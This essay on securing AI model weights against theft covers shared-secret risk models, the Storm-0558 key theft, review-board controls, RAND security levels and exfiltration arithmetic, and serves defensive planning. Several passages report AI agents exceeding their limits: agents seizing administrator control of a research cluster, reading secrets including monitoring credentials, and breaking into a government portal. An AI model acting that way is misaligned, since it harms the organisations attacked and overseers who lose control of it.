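If an attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the machines, and a model is split into ten parts with ten copies of each, the chance of collecting every part in a single round is practically zero. It rises to 1 per cent after 100 rounds, 60 per cent after 300 and over 99.9 per cent after 1,000. The risk accumulates because weights in service do not change, so a part collected in January still fits one collected in June.

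Long and colleagues therefore change the parts at regular intervals. Neighbouring parts each absorb a random mathematical transformation that cancels out between them, so the model gives the same answers, but parts from different periods no longer fit together. In tests on two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, changing the weights every 30 seconds added 3 per cent to response times and 10 per cent to memory use. The attacker must now obtain all the parts within about three consecutive periods. In the example above, the chance of this is less than one in a billion even after a million rounds.

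This defence is meant to stop a thief who collects parts gradually. A stolen administrator credential that opened every machine at once would yield a complete set of current parts, which fit together. The defence therefore lowers the risk from individual machines but barely changes *c*.

An incomplete set also has some value. Long and colleagues note that an attacker could keep the stolen parts fixed and train only the missing ones. Even with a full set of mismatched parts, their attempts to repair the model by further training used at least 60 per cent of the training text needed to build one from scratch. They tested only small models, though, and someone missing one part in ten of an unscrambled model would probably have an easier task.

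### Requiring two approvals

The same arithmetic applies when two people or systems must approve the release of a key. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance a year of obtaining each approval, and the two events are independent, the chance of obtaining both is 0.04 per cent a year, one-fiftieth of the chance when only one approval is required.

Two approvals are rarely fully independent. Suppose one administrator can reset both approvers' logins, and a thief has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of taking over that administrator's account. The combined risk becomes 1 − (1 − 0.0004)(1 − 0.002), or 0.24 per cent. That is still about eight times lower than with a single approval, but five-sixths of the risk now comes from the administrator's account. Adding a third approver whose login the same administrator could reset would reduce the risk only slightly.

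The 0.2 per cent matches a risk of 2 per cent multiplied by a beta factor of 10 per cent, the top of the usual range for well-designed equipment. With a beta factor of 1 per cent, the bottom of that range, the combined risk would be about 0.06 per cent. Such figures are likely to be harder to reach with people and passwords than with pumps. The LiteLLM intruder, for instance, stole two engineers' tokens on the same evening.

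Lowering *c* from 2 to 0.24 per cent reduces the fleet's yearly risk from 3.0 to 1.2 per cent at ten sites, and from 11.3 to 9.7 per cent at 100 sites.

### Thieves who adapt

Pumps do not choose when to fail, whereas a thief looks for the easiest way in. This affects nearly every number above.

If an operator makes its sites ten times harder to break into, some attackers will turn to the shared secrets instead. Suppose this shift doubles *c* to 4 per cent. The risk at 100 sites then falls from 11.3 to 5.0 per cent, rather than to 3.0 per cent. The improvement is still worthwhile, but the operator would overestimate it by using the old value of *c*.

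Thieves also seek out the weakest site. The formula can take a different *p* for each site, and one neglected site at 5 per cent adds as much risk as 50 ordinary sites. An average across the fleet would include that site's risk, but the operator could not identify the site from the average.

Thefts of two approvals are not independent either. A thief who has one has a strong reason to go after the other, and may already be inside the company. If the chance of stealing the first is 2 per cent, and the chance of then getting the second is 20 per cent instead of 2, the combined risk is 0.4 per cent, ten times the figure for independent approvals. Detecting the first theft promptly lowers this risk, because the operator can cancel that approval before the thief gets the second.

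Deliberate choice of targets has one effect that favours large fleets. The formula assumes that every extra site adds its own risk. But if only a few groups can steal weights, and each can mount only a limited number of serious attempts a year, the number of attempts doesn't grow with the fleet. Ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, give a 9.6 per cent annual risk whether there are ten sites or 100. The growth of risk with *N* in the first table is therefore probably too steep at the high end. Risk still grows with *N*, since more sites give thieves more choice and more staff and equipment to target.

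### How weakly history fixes the shared risk

Even in reactor safety, which has decades of records, *c* is hard to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about its common-cause share. For model weights, both numbers are poorly known because no theft has been publicly confirmed.

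The closest evidence for *c* comes from thefts of secrets that opened a whole cloud. If we assume, for illustration, that five large providers were watched for ten years (50 provider-years) and that Microsoft's stolen key in 2023 was the only event, the rate is one in 50, or 2 per cent a year, which is the value of *c* used so far. This estimate is rough, because there could easily have been no events or three.

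A common way to express that doubt is to start with a deliberately vague assumption about the rate, the Jeffreys prior, and update it with the data. In effect this adds half an event to the count, so the mean estimate is 1.5 ÷ 50, or 3 per cent a year. The 95 per cent range runs from roughly 0.2 to 9 per cent, a factor of more than 40. Reactor safety analysts routinely estimate rates from a handful of events, with the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) as a guide.

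The range covers only the luck of the draw. Different ways of counting move it further.

| Assumption | Mean yearly risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One event in 50 provider-years | 3% | 0.2% to 9% |
| One event in 100 provider-years | 1.5% | 0.1% to 5% |
| No events in 50 provider-years | 1% | Nearly 0 to 5% |
| One known event in 50 provider-years, and half of all thefts stay secret | 6% | 0.4% to 19% |

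The row with no events is a crude correction for selection bias. People ask how often cloud providers lose such keys because Microsoft lost one, so counting that case as if it came from a random sample overstates the rate. Leaving it out understates the rate, since the theft did happen.

Accounting for unreported thefts raises the estimate, and such thefts are probably more common when the target is model weights. Customers discovered many of the earlier intrusions by noticing strange activity in their own accounts, but someone who steals weights can run them on private machines, where no customer would see anything. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly warns that, for reactors, rare events with severe consequences may be missing from the records altogether.

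A thief who obtains the secret also might not use it to steal a model. Storm-0558, for example, could have accessed far more than it did. If one in three such thieves used the secret to copy weights, a 3 per cent chance of losing the secret would mean a *c* of 1 per cent. The one-in-three figure is a guess, and it would be higher for thieves who were after the weights.

The 50 provider-years are also not independent trials. Operation Aurora hit Google and more than two dozen other companies in one campaign, so thefts may come in clusters. If so, the true range is wider than the calculated one. The past decade may also be a poor guide to future risk, because AI agents can now carry out long intrusions, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

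This uncertainty matters less in a larger fleet. With ten sites at 0.1 per cent each, moving *c* across its range from 0.2 to 9 per cent raises the total from 1.2 to 9.9 per cent, so the total depends mostly on *c*, which nobody knows well. With 100 sites, the same change raises the total only from 9.7 to 17.7 per cent. Site risk matters more there, since with *c* held at 2 per cent, raising *p* from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent raises the total from 4.9 to 27 per cent. An operator with many sites can learn something about *p* by hiring testers to break into a few of them.

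## Controls that limit what one stolen secret can do

Nobody can say precisely how likely a shared secret is to leak, so operators have good reason to plan for a leak. The Cyber Safety Review Board took this approach in its 2024 report. After talking to all the major US cloud providers, it recommended eight mechanisms that make a stolen key or token less useful or easier to notice. Each was already in use by at least one major provider. The Board thought that any of the eight would have helped in 2023. That seems right for seven of them, but bound tokens would have helped only indirectly.

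### Refusing tokens that nobody issued

After the Aurora break-in of 2009, Google rebuilt its identity system to rely as much as possible on stateful tokens, giving each credential a unique identifier and recording it in a database. If Microsoft's services had checked tokens against such a record, Outlook would have rejected Storm-0558's forgeries even though their signatures were valid.

The Board concedes that outside websites with a "Login with Microsoft" button can't use the database, so the stolen key would still have given access to many of the outside applications that Wiz listed. Google also keeps some stateless tokens, but shortened the time they are valid. The database also adds a dependency for every service. An intruder who could write to it could register forged tokens, but would need the signing key as well.

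Some providers include proprietary data in their tokens, such as a field whose value follows a rule known only to the issuing system. A forger who copies only the visible format gets the field wrong. The Board acknowledged that a careful intruder might spot the pattern and reproduce it, but still thought that an alert on tokens that did not match how Microsoft generated them would probably have let the company stop or detect the intrusion without a customer's help.

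Linkable tokens help after a forged token has been accepted. Storm-0558 exchanged its forged tokens for genuine ones and kept renewing them, and the logs that customers could see did not connect one token with the next. In a linked design, every token carries the identifier of the login it came from. An investigator who finds one bad token can then list everything the intruder did with other tokens from that login, and the provider can cancel them all at once. Linking does not prevent attacks by itself, and it helps customers only if they get the logs.

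### Shortening a key's life and narrowing its reach

The Board suggests rotating keys automatically, perhaps monthly. To replace a signing key without locking anyone out, an operator has to do four things in order:

1. Publish the new public key next to the old one.
2. Wait until every service has refreshed its list of keys.
3. Start signing with the new private key.
4. Wait until the last token signed with the old key has expired, then remove the old public key.

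Performing step 3 too early makes services refuse valid logins, and performing step 4 too early signs people out. Either mistake affects every customer at once. Microsoft made a bad decision when it stopped rotating consumer keys after an outage, but the risk of another outage was real. Automation reduces that risk, partly because a procedure that runs every month is tested far more often than a rare manual one.

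If a key is replaced every month, a thief who copies it at a random moment has on average 15 days to use it. Storm-0558 probably took its key in 2021 and is first known to have used it in 2023, so with monthly rotation the key would have been useless for most of those two years. Rotation helps much less against an intruder who still has access and can take the next key.

Giving each customer a separate key limits what a thief can access, but not for how long. Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues separate secret keys for each customer's users and roles, and the customer's software never sends the secret or signs with it directly. Instead, the software combines the secret with the date, region and service name to compute a signing key that works only for that date, region and service, then uses that key to sign the details of each request. Someone who intercepts a request can at most repeat the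 same action. Oracle requires each tenancy to have its own public and private key pair, and the private key signs every request.

Amazon checks a signature by repeating the customer's calculation, so it must store customers' secrets or values derived from them, and that store would be a very attractive target. In a scheme like Oracle's, the provider needs only the public keys, which are useless to a thief.

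If Microsoft had given each organisation its own signing key and checked it properly, one stolen key would have exposed the mail of one organisation instead of 22. Personal accounts are harder to divide because they don't belong to a tenant, but a provider could split its users into groups and give each group its own key.

### Tokens that work only for their owner

Someone who copies a bound token can't use it without a private key that stays on the owner's device. The Board recommends binding tokens with a standard called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession. The user's program creates a key pair and sends the public key when it logs in, and the identity provider puts a hash of that key in the token. With each request, the program sends the token and a short statement of the request's address and time, signed with the private key.

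Token binding would not have stopped the forgeries, because whoever holds the provider's signing key can write any public key into a token, including their own. It might have stopped the intrusion earlier, in 2021, when the group replayed a token from an engineer's compromised device to enter Microsoft's corporate network. Even then, malware on the device could have used the private key there, unless using it required something like confirmation by the user. The Board argues more modestly that some victims and responders spent a lot of time investigating stolen tokens, which they could have avoided if Microsoft's tokens had been impossible to replay.

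### One library and one vault

A flaw in a common library can spread to the services that use it. In the 2023 case, Microsoft's own libraries lacked the comparison, and the mail developers assumed it was there. Operators can guard against such flaws by testing that each service rejects invalid tokens as well as accepting valid ones. They can send the service a token signed by the wrong identity system, or one naming the wrong tenant, and raise an alarm if it accepts either. Mollema found the actor-token flaw in 2025 with roughly this test. Releasing each new version of the library to a few services first would limit the damage from a fault that the tests miss.

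Isolated key storage usually means a hardware security module, a device that creates a private key internally and signs on request without releasing the key. The Board accepts that such modules may not handle the largest volumes, and in those cases asks for isolated systems that release as little key material as possible. Nobody knows how Storm-0558 got its key, so a module might not have protected it. But most plausible routes, including the crash dump, involve a copy of the key ending up somewhere it should not have been. An intruder who takes over a program with permission to use the module can still get forgeries signed, but only while that access lasts, and the module can log every signature.

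### The same eight controls around model weights

In a fleet that serves a model, these mechanisms can help wherever a system can still refuse a request: at administrators' logins, at the storage that holds the encrypted file, and at the key-release service. They do very little to protect weights already in a server's memory.

| Mechanism | Equivalent in a fleet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
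| Stateful tokens | The key-release service sends a key only for a server start that a separate system has recorded | An intruder who controls the system that records the starts |
| Automated rotation | The operator regularly re-encrypts the weights under a new data key | Theft of the file and its key between two rotations |
| Per-customer keys | Each site has its own data key | Any one site still yields the whole model |
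| Bound tokens | Storage credentials work only from the server that received them | Copying the file through that server |
| Common libraries | One well-tested program checks every attestation | A fault in that program |
| Isolated key storage | The key that protects the data key never leaves a hardware module | Any request that the release policy allows |
| Linkable tokens | A record ties each key release to a server, an image and whoever approved it | Helps only after the event |
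| Hidden marks | Decoy weight files and credentials that no real server ever uses | An intruder who can tell which ones are decoys |

Recording server starts and binding storage credentials seem the most worthwhile controls, because both would hinder a thief who had stolen a cloud role, which the LiteLLM malware tried to collect. Separate keys per site help the least, for the reasons explained with the probability model.

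The automatic rotation that cloud providers offer typically replaces only the key that encrypts the data key. The data key and the encrypted file stay the same, so a thief who already has the data key can still decrypt the file. To prevent this, the operator has to generate a new data key, encrypt the file again with it, and delete the old copies, including backups.

### What Microsoft has changed since

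Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board had reported. By November 2025, Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. The initiative's first progress report, in September 2024, addressed the most obvious failure. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, the consumer and enterprise identity systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their signing keys in hardware security modules.

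| | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise tokens for Microsoft's own applications that its standard library checks | 73% | 90% | 94% | Not given |
| Signing systems running on confidential virtual machines | Not given | The consumer system | Also about 95% of the enterprise system's machines | Not given |
| Isolation of credentials that could cross between tenants or environments | Not given | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
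| Automated detections in use | Not given | Not given | More than 250 | More than 350 |

The figures come from TechTarget and from Microsoft's April 2025 report, online list of objectives, and *Securing our future* (2026). The newer detections flag departures from normal behaviour, as the State Department's rule did in 2023.

The confidential virtual machines rely on the kind of processor protections that researchers with physical access defeated in 2025. Such access is less of a worry in Microsoft's guarded buildings.

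Microsoft's progress reporting is vaguest on two mechanisms that would have mattered most in 2023. It reports "high coverage for critical tokens" for stateful checking and says it has divided its signing keys more finely for "many key types", but gives no percentage for either. In April 2025, five of the initiative's 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three nearly complete and 12 with significant progress. If the total is still 28, ten are further behind, more than two and a half years after Microsoft announced the initiative.

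All of these numbers come from Microsoft. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), an article by one of the Board's members, credits the company with significant effort to clear out old systems, but it reflects one informed person's impression in April 2024, before most of the figures existed. Mollema's work is a tougher outside test, and Microsoft did badly on it. In July 2025, three months after the company reported that one hardened library checked 90 per cent of its enterprise tokens, he showed that he could have accessed almost any other tenant from a test tenant. The 90 per cent figure may be accurate, but it doesn't cover the services that handle the remaining tenth, which are likely to be the oldest.

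The Board advised cloud providers to publish a formal vulnerability record even when customers don't need to act. Microsoft has done so, and by its count, 53 of the 1,096 vulnerabilities it had published since January 2025 were cloud flaws of this kind.

### What became of the Board

The Board had proposed that CISA check such claims each year by finding out which of the recommended practices the big providers had put in place. CISA would publish the answers and name any company that refused to provide them.

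The Board lost its members before it could press for this. In January 2025, in the first week of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The dismissal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board was then looking into Chinese intrusions at US telephone companies and never published a report on them.

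The department's deputy secretary told senators in February that the department would reconstitute the Board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Four senators wrote on 30 May to ask for the Board's return (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

Congress took up the idea of a review board again after AI agents began breaking into real companies. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026. The body's five members would need Senate confirmation and could compel witnesses to testify, whereas the old Board depended on companies' cooperation. They would also study near misses and would not assign blame. The bill covers attacks by AI agents on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so it might not cover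 a human group with a stolen signing key. In November, a bipartisan group proposed a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### RAND's measures for weights

The Board had mailboxes and documents in mind. The most detailed public guidance on protecting AI model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), which is based largely on interviews with 32 experts. It concentrates on the weights because a thief who has them needs little else. Training a leading model at the time cost tens of millions of dollars or more, while running one cost under half a cent per thousand word fragments. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

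RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attacker it should be able to stop. The higher levels also specify how many independent layers of defence an intruder would have to get through.

| Level | Should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | – |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 4 |
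| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 8 |

The layers add protection only if they are independent. If one account can switch off six of the eight, an intruder who steals it has only two left to defeat. Two approvals have the same weakness if one administrator can reset both.

Several of RAND's measures reduce the number of places and ways to access the weights. RAND recommends keeping copies on a few central, closely monitored systems. This is hard to apply to a fleet, because every replica is a copy, and RAND notes that commercial models have to stay available online. An operator can still follow the recommendation for everything else, including backups, researchers' copies and old versions. When deciding how many sites will serve the model, the operator then has to consider that each one adds security risk.

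Narrow interfaces suit a fleet better. RAND observes that most people and programs that use a model don't need unrestricted access to its weights, so an operator can let them request answers or run an approved experiment through an interface that can't return the weights. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which keeps the machine's administrators from bypassing that interface.

Output-rate limits slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large, but a credential shared across many servers weakens this protection. Suppose a server can send out 40 kilobytes of text a second, a generous allowance for a busy one, and the operator blocks every other exit. A terabyte of weights would take 289 days to leave. If a shared credential opened 1,000 such servers and a thief could fill every answer with pieces of the weights, the theft would take about seven hours. Customers would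 notice that, but hiding the data in 1 per cent of the traffic would take only 29 days, or under two days if the thief first compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size. The operator therefore needs to limit each server and also detect small changes spread across the whole fleet.

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for leading AI companies. RAND reports "occasional significant disagreements" among the experts and warns that including a recommendation does not mean every expert supported it. The report also scores how easily each type of attacker could carry out each attack. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. The scores are rounded averages, which can hide a split between people who think a theft is easy and people who think it nearly impossible, so they are better for ranking dangers than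 for estimating probabilities.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to the ideas behind a model. It lists 44 ways to steal them and makes compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part they need, the central defence. A company can divide ideas among teams, but an operator serving model weights has far less room to compartmentalise them because a server can't answer a question with only a tenth of the model.

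### Where the AI companies stand

No leading company has published an independent audit showing which RAND level it meets. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, perhaps a few had begun on level 4, and some were much lower. Thiergart helps lead a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US companies to be able to reach level 5 within three years, so she has good contacts but also a reason to stress how far there is to go.

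Some of the gaps seem to have been basic. Thiergart said in the talk that developers still sometimes kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. She also said it was an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at level 5 at all. If it can't, these fleets will have to settle for a lower level, and their owners will have to decide which models are too dangerous to serve at that level.

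Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to raise the estimate much. Gekker and colleagues write that the world's AI companies, governments and large firms have yet to adopt systematic and lasting security practices. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents took administrator control of a cluster in its research network and read 956 secrets. A level 3 network should withstand a malicious insider, and the agents were in effect insiders. OpenAI may protect its production servers much better than its research systems, though, and security at other companies may differ.

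### Keeping records for as long as they matter

Microsoft could not reconstruct the theft of its key because it no longer had the logs. The Board therefore asks providers to log all access to signing keys and the systems that hold them, to analyse those logs continuously, and to keep them for as long as the key is in use plus at least two years. It suggests keeping the most valuable records for ten years or more.

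It matters when those two years start. The stolen key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021, so two years from then ended on 4 April 2023, about ten weeks before the State Department raised the alarm. An operator who counted from the expiry date could have deleted the evidence just before needing it. Counting from the day services stop accepting the key avoids this.

Microsoft now aims to keep security logs for two years, and six of its seven main categories met its minimum by November 2025. A flat two-year period comes close to the Board's rule when keys last a month, but it would lose most of the history of a key that lasts seven years, as the 2016 key did.

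A stolen copy of a model's weights stays useful for as long as the model is worth running, even if the key used to fetch it has expired or been revoked. Records of who fetched the weights should be kept at least that long. They should also be kept on a system with its own administrators, which makes it harder for an intruder to delete them. The LiteLLM intruder deleted job records within minutes, and the secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

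### Alarms that act before the file has gone

A terabyte can cross an ordinary data-centre link in about 13 minutes, while the fastest detection among the earlier cases, at LiteLLM, took 27 minutes. An alarm that relies on a person to respond will usually come too late to protect model weights, so it has to block the transfer or the key release automatically.

Simple thresholds on request volume are not much use for catching a thief who imitates a normal server start. If a fleet starts 500 servers a day, and each fetches the encrypted file and requests the key, a thief who does the same once adds 0.2 per cent to the day's traffic. Matching requests to planned server starts works better. The system that schedules servers can record each planned start, and the key-release service and the storage system can each require an unused entry for every request or download. The thief's request then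 has no matching entry, however ordinary it looks. Different people should administer the scheduling and the key release, because otherwise one stolen account could create an entry and use it.

Automatic blocking will sometimes stop legitimate activity. If the record of planned starts fails, no new server can load the model, perhaps just as demand jumps or another region goes down. Servers already running would continue, which limits the harm, and an operator could keep some spare servers loaded. Operators will still be strongly tempted to turn the control off after a bad incident, as Microsoft was with key rotation.

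AI companies have sometimes been slow to notice trouble even when their own systems caused it. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of the Australian government's social services agency. According to Johnson, OpenAI learned of this in August, and the prime minister said the company notified his government only on 10 September, through a general email inbox.

### What revocation can still save

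Revoking the stolen key ended Storm-0558's access to new mail, but a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. How much the operator can still protect therefore depends on how far the thief has got.

| What the thief has | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|
| A login or cloud role, but no file | Revoke it, and look for any other access the thief has created |
| The encrypted file | Destroy the data key and encrypt the weights again; the stolen copy stays unreadable if the encryption holds |
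| The data key | Encrypt the weights again and delete every old copy before the thief reaches one |
| Part of the readable weights | Cut off the transfer; the thief has to rebuild the rest by training |
| All the readable weights | Nothing that takes the model back |

An operator in the middle rows has to act fast and in the right order, which is a reason to rehearse. Gekker and colleagues found that specialists ranked prepared response plans for AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness among all measures.

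The last row has loose precedents. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks involved copies that the companies had handed out, but a break-in would have the same aftermath. Meta got some of the links taken down, but copies kept circulating.

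Once the weights have leaked, the owner can only try to influence the people who have them, through courts, sanctions or diplomacy. Specialists in the same survey ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance, above every technical measure.
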